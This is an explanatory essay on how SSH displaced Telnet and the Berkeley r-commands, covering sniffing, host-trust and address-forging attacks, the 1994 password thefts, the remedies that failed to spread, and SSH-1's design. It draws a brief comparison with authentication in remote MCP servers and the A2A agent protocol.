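# How SSH replaced Telnet and the r-commands, and what that suggests for retiring unsafe AI agent protocols

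## Remote login, agent protocols and what it means to replace a default

Remote login means using one computer from another over a network. Administrators run servers this way, and in the 1980s and early 1990s many people at universities and laboratories also used it to reach the machine that held their files and mail. They mostly used Telnet or the r-commands. Telnet, an early internet protocol for using a remote computer's terminal, sent everything in cleartext (unencrypted), so anyone who could see the traffic could read it. The r-commands, a group of programs from the Berkeley version of Unix, often let a user in without a password because the connection appeared to come from a familiar machine. SSH (Secure Shell), a protocol for encrypted and authenticated remote login, came out in July 1995 and took over from both, though hundreds of thousands of Telnet servers were still reachable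 in 2026.

Telnet and the r-commands were insecure defaults, meaning unsafe settings or protocols that people get unless they change them. Some of the protocols that connect AI agents to other software also have insecure defaults. An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, which may give it access to a company's customer records or a person's email. Without knowing fairly concretely what each protocol does when two machines connect, it is hard to judge whether the history of SSH is any guide to retiring the unsafe versions of these newer protocols.

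### What Telnet sends

*Telnet Protocol Specification* (Postel and Reynolds, 1983), published in May of that year, defines the version of Telnet that became the internet standard. The user's Telnet client connects to a Telnet server on the remote computer. Each end acts as if it were talking to a very simple imaginary terminal with a keyboard and a printer. By default, the client sends typed text one complete line at a time. The two ends can also agree to send each character as the user types it, which is usual for interactive work on Unix.

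The remote computer then prompts for a user name and password. The client sends both in ASCII, the standard numerical code for letters and digits, as it does everything else. The password does not appear on the user's screen because the remote computer does not echo it back, but it still crosses the network as readable text, as do all the commands and output that follow.

Telnet lets the two ends negotiate extras. Either side may propose an option and the other may decline it, but neither may refuse to turn an option off, because every Telnet program has to support the bare terminal. This made the protocol easy to extend, but it also meant that safer login arrived as one more extra. The RFC Editor's *Telnet Authentication Option* of 1993 gave the two ends a way to prove their identities to each other, but its default was to exchange no authentication information. Two Telnet programs that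 agree on no options still have a working session, in cleartext. Engineers call this fallback, meaning that a program continues to accept an older protocol or version when the other side does not support the new one.

On the local networks of the time, potentially everyone could see the traffic. In *Ethernet*, Metcalfe and Boggs (1976) described a shared cable that carries each packet (the small addressed unit in which networks carry data) to every connected machine. Each machine checks the address and normally ignores packets meant for others, but the hardware doesn't enforce this, and Metcalfe and Boggs wrote plainly that any station can copy any packet. They left security to higher-level protocols, but Telnet, which was one of these, did not provide it.

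A computer in promiscuous mode reads all the packets that reach it, including those addressed to other machines. Administrators used this mode for legitimate tasks such as finding faults. *Sniffer FAQ* (Klaus, 1995) explained that an intruder who had broken into a single computer could also use it to collect the passwords of everyone logging in across the same cable. This is called sniffing, and CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University that handles security incidents, warned in 1994 that intruders were doing it across the internet. Klaus recommended newer hubs that passed each machine only its own packets. These helped with the shared cable but didn't protect packets on the other networks they crossed on the way to a distant computer. An intruder using a machine on the local network could also still redirect other machines' traffic through it.

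### The r-commands and host trust

The r-commands came with 4.2BSD, the version of Unix that Berkeley released in August 1983. The three main ones were rlogin for logging in, rsh for running a single command on another machine, and rcp for copying files. In the 1995 column *Trusted Hosts*, Farrow traced them to a time when the Berkeley programmers had not finished adapting Telnet and wanted something simpler in the meantime. The ARPANET, the internet's predecessor, then had about 200 sites, and convenience mattered more than security.

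The r-commands were convenient because of host trust, which lets a user in without a password if the connection appears to come from a listed machine. In Farrow's example, the administrator of a computer called violet adds another computer, daisy, to the file /etc/hosts.equiv. Anyone with the same account name on both machines can then go from daisy to violet without a password, on the assumption that daisy has already checked who they are. Users can make similar arrangements for their own accounts with a .rhosts file in their home directory. If rik on violet writes the line "daisy rfarrow" there, rfarrow on daisy can log in to violet as rik.

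To log a user in, an rlogin client sends the server only an empty string, the user's name on the client machine, the name they want to use on the server, and their terminal's type and speed (Kantor, *BSD Rlogin*, 1991). None of this is secret or proves who the user is. The server relies instead on two facts about the connection, which the Berkeley manual page *rlogind* (1989) describes.

The server first checks the source port, a number that identifies which program on the connecting computer the connection belongs to. It drops any connection whose source port is outside the range 512 to 1023, because Berkeley Unix allowed only programs running with administrator's powers to use ports below 1024. A connection from such a port had therefore presumably come from the real rlogin program, which reports the user's true name, and not from a program a student had written to send somebody else's.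 The server then converts the source address to a host name and compares it with the entries in hosts.equiv and .rhosts. If it finds a match, it lets the user in. If it doesn't, rlogin asks for a password, which crosses the network in cleartext as with Telnet, while rsh and rcp refuse the connection.

Much therefore depended on every machine on the list being honest and well run. Bellovin's *A Look Back at “Security Problems in the TCP/IP Protocol Suite”*, a 1989 paper reissued with later commentary, points out that the port rule was a Berkeley convention with no basis in the internet standards. The rule also meant nothing on a personal computer, where the owner is the administrator. The Berkeley programmers knew about the problem. Under "Bugs", the manual page states that the procedure "assumes the integrity of each client machine and the connecting medium", and adds that this is insecure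 but useful in an open environment.

This kind of trust also spreads from machine to machine. Suppose violet's administrator trusts daisy but not boffo, and daisy's administrator trusts boffo. A user on boffo can still reach violet by logging in to daisy first. Kantor warned that one compromised machine opens all the systems that trust it, and suggested allowing passwordless login from a single workstation to the others but never among the others.

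According to Farrow, every release of Sun Microsystems' SunOS up to 4.1.4, the latest at the time, came with a hosts.equiv file that contained only a plus sign, the wildcard. A newly installed Sun workstation therefore trusted every user except the administrator on every machine that could reach it. Because all Sun workstations had standard accounts such as "bin", an intruder could log in as bin from anywhere without a password. Farrow explained that the plus sign made new workstations easier to use on a network, which is how many insecure defaults come about.

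### Readable traffic and believed addresses

Outsiders could read Telnet traffic. With host trust, the flaw was that the server accepted a network address as proof of identity. Fixing one of these flaws can leave the other in place, though they are easy to confuse because both let strangers into other people's accounts and the r-commands had both.

Morris (1985), in *A Weakness in the 4.2BSD Unix TCP/IP Software*, showed why a packet's source address does not prove who sent it. The sending machine writes its own source address on each packet, and nothing in 4.2BSD or the underlying protocols could check it. When a forger pretending to be the host daisy opens a connection to the host violet, violet's reply goes to the real daisy, and it contains a sequence number that the forger has to acknowledge before sending anything. In 4.2BSD that number was easy to guess. It rose by 128 every second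 and by 64 after each new connection, so the forger could open a legitimate connection first, note the number, and add 64. The forger also had to keep the real daisy from rejecting a connection it had not started, which Morris did by flooding one of its ports with connection requests. The forger could then send violet a command without seeing any reply, and one command is often enough. Morris reported that the method, which did not involve reading anyone's password, worked fairly reliably.

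An easier attack exploited name lookups. The r-commands looked up a name for the incoming address, and whoever owns a block of internet addresses controls the names that such a lookup returns. Bellovin noted that an attacker could register a trusted machine's name for their own address. Looking up that name's address and checking that it matches the incoming one stops this attack, provided the trusted name's own records are secure.

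Encrypting the connection would not have helped here, because a server that accepts a false name will also accept it over an encrypted line. Stronger authentication at login, however, still leaves the rest of the session readable. Ylönen (1996), in *SSH*, argued that authentication without secrecy is not enough, because the user is likely to type a password for some other machine or service during the session, and anyone watching the network can then read it. When the r-commands rely on host trust, no password crosses the network for a sniffer to capture, which Farrow counted as an advantage. But the sniffer can still capture the names of the two machines and the account, which are all an attacker needs if the server accepts whatever names it receives.

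Security engineers distinguish between encryption, authentication and authorization. Encryption makes data readable only to the holder of a key, so someone who copies the packets of an encrypted login cannot recover the password from them. Authentication establishes who is at the other end, for example when a server sends a random number and the client answers in a way that only the owner of a particular key could. Authorization determines what that party may do. Bellovin used junk email to illustrate the difference between authentication and authorization. A spammer who sends mail from a domain they own will pass any check of identity, even though the recipient never agreed to receive the mail.

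### MCP, A2A and the keys to other people's accounts

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, connects AI applications to tools and data. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes its parts. The host is the application the user sees, such as Claude Desktop or the programming editor Cursor. Inside the host, a client manages the connection to a server, a separate program that offers tools the model can call, along with data and ready-made prompts. For example, when a user asks about last month's orders, the client has already obtained the server's list of tools, and the model picks one that searches the order database. The client sends the request, and the server runs the search and returns the result for the model to read. A local server runs on the user's own computer,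 where the host starts it and exchanges messages with it directly, so there is no network traffic between them to intercept. A remote server is a web service that anyone who can reach its address can try to use, and the first version of the specification did not require it to authenticate them.

Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), introduced in 2025, lets one agent delegate a task to another, which may belong to a different company. For example, a travel-planning agent might ask an airline's agent to find and hold a seat. The airline's agent decides how to do this, possibly with tools that the first agent never sees, whereas with MCP the first agent would choose a particular tool and supply the inputs.

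Operators who want to keep strangers out of a remote server mostly choose between two methods. One is a static key, a long string that the operator issues and the user pastes into the client's settings. The client sends the key with every request, and much like a password, it works for anyone who has a copy until someone revokes or replaces it. Static keys suit a server with one user, or a few users whom the operator sets up by hand, but as Zhou and colleagues point out, they provide no standard way for a user to log in, give consent and link an account.

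OAuth does provide one. It is a standard that lets a user grant an application limited access to an account through a token instead of a password. The application, called the client, sends the user to a login page run by the authorization server, which issues the tokens. The user logs in there and approves the access. The server then gives the client a short-lived code, which the client exchanges for a token. The client never learns the password, and the token can be limited to reading a calendar, for example. Because someone who intercepted the code might try to exchange it first, MCP's rules also require the client to generate a secret at the start, send only a value derived from it, and present the secret itself when exchanging the code.

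Zhou and colleagues found 7,973 live remote MCP servers through internet search engines for security researchers. Of these, 41% exposed their tools with no authentication, 30% used OAuth and 29% used static tokens or keys. Most of the unauthenticated servers they sampled looked like tests or demonstrations, but one gave access to more than 5,000 customer records.

### Three dates for one replacement

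The displacement of one protocol by another has three dates. The first is when a usable replacement exists, the second is when most use has moved to it, and the third is when the old protocol is turned off. These dates may be years or decades apart, and a single "replaced in" year doesn't show which one the speaker means. When people say that SSH replaced Telnet in 1995, they are giving the first date.

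Ylönen published SSH in July 1995, intending it to replace rsh, rlogin, rcp and Telnet. By June 1996, thousands or tens of thousands of sites in at least 50 countries were using it. Ylönen did not know how many people used it, and a count of users would not have shown how many still used Telnet as well.

The second date depends on what one counts. Administrators may type nearly all their commands over SSH while many devices still accept Telnet connections, so counting sessions would give a different year from counting servers. The r-commands lingered too. In *Berkeley Unix networking r programs*, a Stanford user guide last revised in August 2004, Farrell still called them easier and more versatile than Telnet, but cautioned that some system managers disabled them. SSH also does not account for all of the move away from Telnet. Bellovin linked the relative decline of Unix-style remote login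 to the rise of Microsoft Windows, and a person who no longer logs in to a shared Unix machine may not need a replacement for Telnet.

Telnet has not reached the third date because of its installed base, the software and devices already in use that depend on it. Bellovin observed that bugs in a particular program come and go, but flaws in a protocol are very hard to fix while staying compatible with the installed base. Deprecation, an official notice that people should stop using something, can come at any stage, and the old software often runs just as well afterward.

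## The password thefts of 1994 and the remedies that did not spread

Engineers knew about both flaws in the old login protocols long before intruders made much use of them. Metcalfe and Boggs wrote in 1976 that any station on an Ethernet could copy any packet, but Bellovin (2002) recalled in a mailing list message that widespread password sniffing began only in 1993. Morris explained in February 1985 how to exploit host trust by forging a trusted machine's address, but the first widely reported attack of this kind took place in December 1994.

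### A decade of warnings

Morris ended the report with possible defenses. Computers could choose their sequence numbers at random, though a forger could open any number of test connections and look for patterns. Networks could guarantee that every packet carried its sender's true address, but that depended on the hardware and would fail once a packet passed through a gateway, a computer that joins two networks. Morris thought it might work if computers trusted only machines on their own physical network and gateways rejected any packet that came from outside with an inside address.

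In November 1988, the month Morris released a self-copying program that spread across the internet, a Usenet notice headed *Morris Tech Report* gave instructions for ordering the report from Bell Laboratories. The following April, Bellovin published the original paper on security problems in TCP/IP, the internet's basic protocols. He called reliance on source addresses "extremely dangerous" and compared it to a weak lock on a filing cabinet, which may deter a more or less honest passer-by but not anyone determined to get in.

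Bellovin also showed that following the official standard would not make sequence numbers safe. The standard called for a counter that rises by 250,000 a second, compared with 128 in 4.2BSD. But the number would still depend on the time, so an attacker who could predict a packet's round-trip time to within 10 milliseconds would have only about 2,500 numbers to try. Bellovin estimated that, at five seconds a try, the attacker would have a reasonable chance of success after about two hours and would be nearly certain to succeed within a day.

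Vendors did little about it. In the later commentary on the paper, Bellovin wrote that sequence number attacks got hardly any attention elsewhere until the December 1994 attack. He had heard that analysts in the classified world studied such attacks and decided they were not feasible. According to a 2001 column in Network World, vendors generally tried to close the hole after the 1994 attack but left out the further protections Bellovin had recommended.

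### The advisory of February 1994

CERT published *Ongoing Network Monitoring Attacks* (advisory CA-94:01) on February 3, 1994. In a single week, reports of sniffing had grown from a few isolated cases to signs that intruders might have compromised tens of thousands of systems, according to a summary in USENIX's *CERT advisories*.

The intruders first used an unpatched security hole to gain administrator powers on a computer. They then installed a sniffer, a program that recorded up to the first 128 keystrokes of every new Telnet, rlogin or FTP session visible from that machine. (FTP, the File Transfer Protocol, also sent passwords in cleartext.) Those keystrokes usually included the name of the remote computer, the account and the password. The intruders typically also replaced some system programs with versions that hid the sniffer and let them back in later. Each stolen password could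 get them into another computer, where they could try the same again.

CERT told everyone at sites with remote access to change their passwords. It also told administrators of Sun and Solbourne workstations to remove the feature that made promiscuous mode possible, if they didn't need it. Administrators had to change the most important passwords by some route other than Telnet, rlogin or FTP, since a sniffer would record the new ones too. CERT described removing the feature as a workaround. Some sites reported that intruders put the feature back, and CERT later saw sniffers for other systems. CERT believed the only effective long-term solution was to stop sending reusable passwords in cleartext. An appendix listed one free package and four commercial suppliers for one-time passwords, which are useless to anyone who records them.

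Five days after the advisory, about 30 internet engineers met in California for a security workshop. Their *Report of IAB Workshop on Security in the Internet Architecture* (Braden, Clark and colleagues, 1994) called it urgent to secure the protocols, including Telnet, that administrators used to manage routers, the machines that direct traffic between networks. The engineers expected the design work to be straightforward, because suitable authentication methods already existed. By August the press was reporting attacks on routers, and CERT later added that intruders had captured router logins with sniffers and changed the routers' settings. Farber (1994), in *HACK ATTACKS ON NETWORK INFRASTRUCTURE*, commented that everyone had known for years that the network was vulnerable, but "It was cheaper to hope it would not happen."

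On March 22, McNulty testified to Congress about the thefts on behalf of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that sets computer security standards for unclassified government systems. In *Security on the Internet*, McNulty (1994) said that the attackers had exploited known weaknesses in ways people had foreseen, so the incident mostly made old lessons more urgent. The incident was also not over, because nobody could identify and notify every user whose password had been stolen, and many of those notified would not bother to change it.

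McNulty testified about sniffers on hundreds of systems and stolen logins for "potentially thousands" of accounts, while CERT wrote that intruders had captured access information for tens of thousands of systems. The sniffer count is compatible with CERT's figure, because one sniffer can collect passwords for many machines. But tens of thousands of systems should mean at least as many accounts, so McNulty's account estimate conflicts with CERT's figure. Neither estimate came with an explanation of how it was made, so the scale of the thefts is uncertain by a factor of perhaps ten.

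McNulty also blamed badly run computers and reusable passwords, and argued that encrypting network traffic would not have helped because the sniffers ran on machines where the messages were unencrypted. This is true of sessions that began or ended on a compromised machine. But the sniffers also recorded sessions between other computers on the same network, and end-to-end encryption would have hidden those passwords. The distinction mattered for the choice of remedy, because one-time passwords protect the login in both cases and encryption protects everything else the user types or reads.

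### Forged addresses and stolen sessions

The sniffers exploited readable traffic, but on Christmas Day 1994 an intruder used the other flaw, host trust, to attack computers belonging to Tsutomu Shimomura, a physicist and security expert at the San Diego Supercomputer Center. Shimomura (1995) reconstructed the attack from recorded packets in *Technical details of the attack described by Markoff in NYT*. The intruder looked for signs of which machines trusted each other, then forged a connection to a workstation so that it seemed to come from a server the workstation trusted. This was essentially the method Morris had described. Less than 16 seconds after the first forged packet, a single forged command made the workstation trust everybody. About half an hour later, the intruder used the workstation to take over a user's existing login session on a third computer.

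CERT's *IP Spoofing Attacks and Hijacked Terminal Connections* (1995) followed on January 23 and treated the two steps as separate attacks. Forging addresses worked against the r-commands and other services that accepted an address as proof of identity. CERT said the best prevention was a router that blocks packets coming from outside with an inside address, which is half of what Morris had suggested ten years earlier. It also suggested blocking rlogin and rsh from the internet or, if that was impossible, disabling them. There was no specific defense against the hijacking tool except to keep intruders from gaining an administrator's powers.

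This attack got a lot of publicity relative to the number of people it affected. University of Pittsburgh's *Latest attack on the Internet yields no casualties here, CIS says* (1995) cited a newspaper report of at least five known victims since late December, including Loyola University of Chicago, the University of Rochester and Drexel University. It compared this with the more than 3.9 million hosts (connected computers) on the internet in October 1994. Mike Bright, a member of the university's computing staff, said that people had known about address forging for ten years but seldom used it because it was complicated, and that an intruder could more easily walk down the hall and read passwords off sticky notes.

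The sniffer attacks were much larger, but they too affected a small part of the network. If "tens of thousands" meant 40,000 systems, that was about 1% of the hosts on the internet in October 1994, and a somewhat larger share in February, when the internet was smaller. Most administrators probably knew of no losses of their own. They had only read about the harm, but they would have to put the remedies in place themselves.

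### Kerberos

Kerberos, which MIT developed in the 1980s, relies on a central server that shares a secret key with every user and machine. A user's key comes from their password. When the user wants to log in to a remote computer, the server generates a new session key and encrypts one copy with the user's key and another with the remote computer's key. The user's software decrypts its own copy and forwards the other to the remote computer. If both sides have the same session key, each has good reason to believe that the other is who it claims to be, and the password has not crossed the network.

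A sniffer therefore gets no password to reuse, and forging an address doesn't help someone without the key. In August 1995, CERT added a note to its advisory from that year saying that, as far as it had been told, services using Kerberos for authentication should not be vulnerable to address forging. But Bellovin had warned in 1989 that an attacker might be able to take over the connection unless the two programs also used the session key to encrypt the whole conversation. Another risk was that an intruder who broke into the central server could get everybody's keys.

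Kerberos required a lot of work from administrators, who had to run and secure a central server, register every user and machine, and install versions of Telnet and other programs that supported it. Vincenzetti, Taino and Bolognesi (1995), in *STEL*, described it as large and complicated to install, since a site needed a whole Kerberos environment before it could use the Kerberos version of Telnet. Safford, Schales and Hess (1993), who presented a simpler alternative in *Secure RPC Authentication (SRA) for TELNET and FTP*, listed technical complexity, poor vendor support and organizational problems as the drawbacks of Kerberos and similar systems.

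The organizational problems were worst between institutions. Each central server covers a realm, the set of users and machines registered with it. Before a visitor from another realm can log in, the administrators of both realms have to make an arrangement. *Texas A&M University Anarchistic Key Authorization (AKA)* (Safford, Hess and Schales, 1996) lists this difficulty among the main differences between Kerberos and AKA, which had no realms. Much of the remote login in the early 1990s was between universities and laboratories that had no administrator in common.

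### S/KEY one-time passwords

S/KEY, the free package in CERT's appendix, came from Bellcore, the research company of the regional American telephone companies. *The S/KEY One-Time Password System* (Haller, 1995) describes how it works. The user chooses a secret phrase. A program combines it with the seed, a non-secret word from the server, and reduces the result to a 64-bit number, *s*. The program then applies a function *f* that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse.

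Suppose the user sets the system up for 500 logins. The first password is the result of applying *f* to *s* 500 times, the second is the result of applying it 499 times, and so on. The server stores only the last password it accepted, *p*. When the user sends a new password, *q*, the server computes *f*(*q*) and lets the user in if the answer equals *p*. It then stores *q* in place of *p*. An attacker who sniffs *q* or steals it from the server cannot log in with it, because the server now accepts only a number that gives *q* when *f* is applied to it, and finding that number would mean running *f* backward.

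S/KEY solves password theft without a central server or encrypted traffic, but it protects only the login. Haller wrote that it does not stop an eavesdropper from reading private information or an attacker from intercepting and changing packets. CERT's January 1995 advisory described how an intruder with the hijacking tool could wait until the user had logged in and then take over the session. A one-time password makes no difference to this attack, because it works however the user logs in.

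The S/KEY login also had weaknesses. Vincenzetti and colleagues noted that it was open to dictionary attacks, in which an attacker who has recorded a password tries likely secret phrases until one produces it. Users could reveal the phrase by accident, too. The calculator that produced the passwords carried a reminder not to use it while logged in over Telnet, because that would send the phrase across the network in cleartext.

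Users had to do most of the work. Before each login they had to run a calculator program on their own computer or look up the next password on a printed list, which someone could steal or photocopy. The password was six short English words, such as "CORD AD FLY FEAR NAY ARAB", so that people could type it. After a few hundred logins they had to set up a new sequence. Administrators had to install the server software on each machine, though there were programs for centralizing this.

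S/KEY spread further than many remedies. Vincenzetti and colleagues called it very popular, and in Japan the WIDE Project, which ran a large research network, began using it on its main hosts in 1994. A newer function, MD5, became available after people had started using S/KEY, but Haller kept the older MD4 because so many client programs were already in use. Some sites built similar systems with MD5 anyway, and these did not work with the standard clients. An official standards-track version, *A One-Time Password System* (Haller and Metz, 1996), did not appear until May 1996.

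Other one-time passwords came from hardware. A SecurID card, for example, contained a clock and displayed a number that changed over time, which the user typed in. Nobody could copy the card as they could a printed list. But every user needed one, and Vincenzetti and colleagues wrote that the cards were not widespread on the internet. At least one competing product used an encryption method whose export was restricted by US law.

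### SRA

SRA dates from October 1993, four months before the CERT advisory. Safford and colleagues built it at Texas A&M University from part of Secure RPC, Sun's system for secure calls between programs on different computers. They wanted something a site could install immediately, without a key server or any change in what users did.

SRA used the Diffie–Hellman method, which lets two computers agree on a secret key while an eavesdropper listens. Both know a large prime number *P* and a base *g*. The client picks a secret number *a* and sends the remainder of *g*^*a* after division by *P*. The server picks *b* and sends the remainder of *g*^*b*. Each raises the number it received to the power of its own secret number and takes the remainder again, so both get the remainder of *g*^(*ab*). Someone who has seen only the two messages would have to recover *a* or *b*, which is extremely hard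 if *P* is large enough. SRA used the resulting key to encrypt the user name and password.

SRA's *P* was too small at 192 bits, a length chosen to stay compatible with existing Sun software. Vincenzetti and colleagues considered it insecure. SRA was also vulnerable to an attacker between the two computers, who could agree on one key with the client and another with the server, then read everything they sent. Safford and colleagues knew this but judged it a minor risk compared with the sniffing that was already happening, and their judgment was reasonable given the attacks of early 1994.

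The larger limitation was that SRA encrypted only the login, leaving the rest of the session readable and open to hijacking. Someone who had read the code explained this in a message that Richard (1994) forwarded to the Cypherpunks mailing list as *SRA telnet and ftp (FYI)*. The writer called SRA nice work but wanted to correct a misunderstanding about what it protected. Encrypting the whole session would probably have been easy to add.

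Users had to do almost nothing to use SRA, and administrators only had to replace the Telnet and FTP programs at both ends. The new programs used Telnet's own negotiation to check whether the other side had SRA, so they still worked with the old ones and could be installed one machine at a time. If the other side did not have SRA, however, the login fell back to cleartext, and in 1994 computers at other institutions rarely had it.

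The developers of FreeBSD, a free descendant of Berkeley Unix, later added session encryption to SRA and included it in their encryption distribution so that encrypted Telnet would become standard. They still warned about its short keys and its vulnerability to man-in-the-middle attacks. The developer who added the code noted that it was probably subject to US export restrictions, even though it had turned up at a university in Germany.

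### Whether visible harm brings replacement

The events of 1994 are a fairly direct test of whether people replace an unsafe protocol once it has visibly hurt them. The thefts were in the news and before Congress, and CERT had identified the cause. Remedies were available, some of them free, but they did not spread. In June 1995, Vincenzetti and colleagues still knew of no really satisfying package that an average administrator could install and maintain. They worked for the Italian incident response team at the University of Milan, had recorded many sniffing attacks in Italy, and had spent about three years on their own replacement. SSH came out the following month, after a sniffer had turned up at Ylönen's university in Helsinki.

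The remedies did not spread largely because the ones that were easy to adopt left a lot exposed, while the stronger ones needed many people to cooperate. An administrator who installed SRA gained little until other sites did the same. An administrator who required S/KEY inconvenienced users every day and still could not protect their sessions. Kerberos could offer more, but it took a lot of work to set up and covered only machines under the same arrangement. McNulty listed similar obstacles: commercial products that did not work with each other, high prices in small markets, a culture that valued openness, and an internet with no central management to impose requirements. McNulty also observed that most systems arrived with the settings that were easiest to install and use, which were usually also the least secure.

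Patents and export law made it harder for the remedies to spread. Engineers at the February 1994 workshop asked why an official standard for secure email had so few users, and suggested reasons including slow and poor implementations, a patented algorithm, and US export restrictions that made vendors less enthusiastic. The comparison with S/KEY isn't exact, since S/KEY didn't need that algorithm, but a vendor that sold Unix workstations worldwide had the same reasons to hesitate to add encryption to its standard Telnet.

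Only 17 months passed between the CERT advisory and the release of SSH, which was a short test of the other remedies. S/KEY or an improved SRA might eventually have become standard if SSH had not arrived, but the later history of email makes this less likely. About fifteen years after the 1989 paper, and a decade after the thefts, Bellovin reported that simple passwords were still the most common way of logging in to fetch mail. An encrypted version was available by then, but most people did not use it.

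The thefts did bring S/KEY more users, push vendors into partial repairs and change what engineers expected of new protocols. Participants at a March 1997 workshop agreed that security was not optional and that designers had to include it from the beginning (Bellovin, 1998, *Report of the IAB Security Architecture Workshop*). The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets the internet's technical standards, later stopped approving protocols whose only required form of authentication was a cleartext password. That helped with new protocols but did not remove Telnet from the computers that already ran it.

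The best counterexample is Kerberos, which did succeed inside managed organizations. MIT ran it across its own campus, the San Diego Supercomputer Center used it, and Microsoft later made it the standard way to log in to Windows networks. It could become the default in such places because one group of administrators chose the software, ran the key server and could require everyone to use it. The effort that put off a small department also served thousands of users there. But a researcher in Milan who needed an account at a laboratory in California was outside any such arrangement, and Telnet was still the program that worked everywhere.

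## SSH in 1995 and why it spread

In early 1995, an intruder ran a password sniffer on the network of Helsinki University of Technology, where Tatu Ylönen was a researcher. According to Barrett and Silverman's *History of SSH*, written in late 2000, Ylönen wrote SSH for his own use after this attack and decided to release it when test versions began to attract attention. He did not mention the attack in the SSH announcement or his 1996 paper, so the story depends on accounts from years later, but the timing fits. According to SC Media's *How a 1995 hacking incident led this researcher to create secure shell*, which introduces a podcast with Ylönen, he released SSH about three months after he first read about cryptography. The SSH source file *readconf.c* (Ylönen, 1995) has a creation date of April 22, and SSH came out on July 12.

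Two days before the release, Ylönen emailed the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority to ask for an official port number. In the email, which he later reprinted in *SSH Port* (Ylönen, 2017), he wrote that he planned to distribute the program freely and get it "into as wide use as possible". He asked for port 22, which was free and lay between FTP's port 21 and Telnet's port 23, because he thought that number would make SSH look more credible. Joyce Reynolds, who had written the Telnet specification with Jon Postel, assigned it to him within a day.

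*ANNOUNCEMENT* (Ylönen, 1995) introduced SSH to Cypherpunks, a mailing list for people interested in cryptography. Six days later, a reader forwarded the message to Bugtraq, a list about security holes. Ylönen presented SSH as a complete replacement for rlogin, rsh and rcp, and added Telnet in the 1996 paper.

### An SSH-1 connection, step by step

SSH-1, the first version of the protocol, relies on RSA, an encryption method with a public key and a private key. The public key consists of a large number *n* and an exponent *e*. To encrypt a number *m*, the sender computes *m*^*e* and keeps the remainder after division by *n*. The owner of the private key raises the result to a secret exponent *d*, takes the remainder again and gets *m* back. To work out *d* from the public key, an attacker would have to find the two prime numbers whose product is *n*. For an *n* of the size SSH normally used,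 this was far beyond the computers of 1995.

Ylönen described the connection in the 1996 paper, and in more detail in a draft specification from November 1995, *The SSH (Secure Shell) Remote Login Protocol* (Ylönen, 1995). The client first connects to port 22 on the server, and the two programs exchange lines of readable text containing their version numbers. An attacker may have diverted the connection to another machine, so the client cannot yet tell from the address which machine it has reached.

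The server then sends two public RSA keys. The host key, normally 1024 bits long, identifies the machine and stays the same. The server key, normally 768 bits, changes every hour, and the server never saves it to disk. The server also sends a random number that the client must return. A forger who cannot see the server's replies, as in the attack Morris described, cannot return it.

The client compares the host key with the keys it has stored for known machines. If the key is acceptable, the client generates a random 256-bit session key, *k*, and chooses an encryption method that the server supports. It combines *k* with a value computed from the two public keys and the server's random number, which ties the message to this connection. It encrypts the result with the server key, then with the host key, and sends it. If we write these two encryptions as *S* and *H* and ignore the combining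 step, the message is *H*(*S*(*k*)). The smaller key comes first because its output has to fit inside the larger one.

An eavesdropper would need both private keys to recover *k*. The host key ensures that only the intended machine can read the message, and the server key protects old sessions. If an intruder records a session in March and steals the host key from the server's disk in May, they can remove the outer layer of encryption. But the server discarded the inner layer's private key within about an hour of the connection, so the recording is still unreadable.

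The server decrypts *k*, and both sides start using it to encrypt everything they send. The server's first encrypted message is a confirmation, which proves that the server owns the host key it sent, because only a machine with both private keys could have recovered *k*. All of this happens before the user sends a password.

Next, the client sends the user name and tries to prove who the user is. The simplest way is an ordinary password, which a sniffer can now record only in encrypted form. Users can also log in with their own RSA keys. The server keeps a list of the public keys authorized for the account, encrypts a random 256-bit number with one of them and sends it to the client. The client decrypts the number and returns a short digest of it combined with data about the session. Only someone with the private key can produce the right digest, which is useless in any other session.

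Finally, the client asks for a terminal and starts a shell (the program that reads typed commands) or runs a single command. SSH encrypts everything in the session and includes a checksum in each packet to reveal tampering, though Ylönen was already replacing the checksum with a stronger method in 1996. S/KEY and SRA had protected only the login. SSH was also meant to prevent someone who took over a connection after the login from doing anything except cutting it off.

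### Trust on first use

The exchange proves that the server owns the host key it sent, but not that this key belongs to the machine the user wanted. On a first connection, the client has nothing to compare the key with. Ylönen planned to use a public key infrastructure, in which trusted organizations vouch for who owns which key, but no suitable one existed in 1996. In the meantime, SSH normally accepted an unknown server's key at the first connection, stored it and checked later connections against it, an approach called trust on first use.

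An attacker who controls the network path during the first connection can substitute their own key, which the client will store. The attacker can then read the user's password, use it to log in to the real server, and relay data between the two so that nothing looks wrong. To stay hidden, the attacker has to keep intercepting the user's connections, because the client will receive a different key the first time it reaches the real server. According to the *ssh man page* (1995), the client then warned the user and disabled password login.

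This was a much smaller risk than the one people were already taking. The sniffers of 1994 only recorded traffic, so they would not have exposed any passwords, even on a first connection. SRA had been vulnerable to a man-in-the-middle attack at every login.

Administrators could avoid the risk by distributing a file of known host keys and setting the client to refuse all others. The manual page described this strict setting as somewhat annoying for people who often connected to new machines. In April 1997 the developers added a third setting, which asked the user before storing a new key, and by 1998 it was the default. A user with no other way to check the key could only guess whether it was genuine, so the prompt probably stopped few attacks.

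In *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?*, a study for the Internet Architecture Board, Thaler and Aboba (2008) called this model a "leap of faith". They wrote that experts criticized it at first but users liked it, and that it was one of the main reasons for SSH's success. Telnet with Kerberos required a central key server. IPsec, which encrypts traffic between computers at a lower level, required either a public key infrastructure or keys the two sides had shared in advance. Thaler and Aboba judged that all three had comparable benefits, but the alternatives to SSH were much more burdensome to adopt and could require work from people who got nothing out of it.

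### The cost of switching

Users of the r-commands had little to learn. They typed "ssh violet" instead of "rlogin violet", and could still add a command to run on the other machine, as with rsh.

They could also keep their .rhosts files. In the earlier example, rik's file on violet lets rfarrow log in from daisy. An SSH server on violet checks the file as before, but it also needs a copy of daisy's public host key, which it uses to encrypt a random challenge. A machine that has only forged daisy's address cannot answer the challenge. In Ylönen's draft specification, the old method, which lacks this check, was disabled by default. According to the manual page, .rhosts combined with host keys was the main form of authentication at most sites.

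This removed the weakness that Morris had found, but SSH kept part of host trust. Violet still relied on daisy to report the user's name correctly, and trust could still spread from machine to machine. Users could avoid this by logging in with their own RSA keys, which did not depend in the same way on the honesty of the client machine's administrator.

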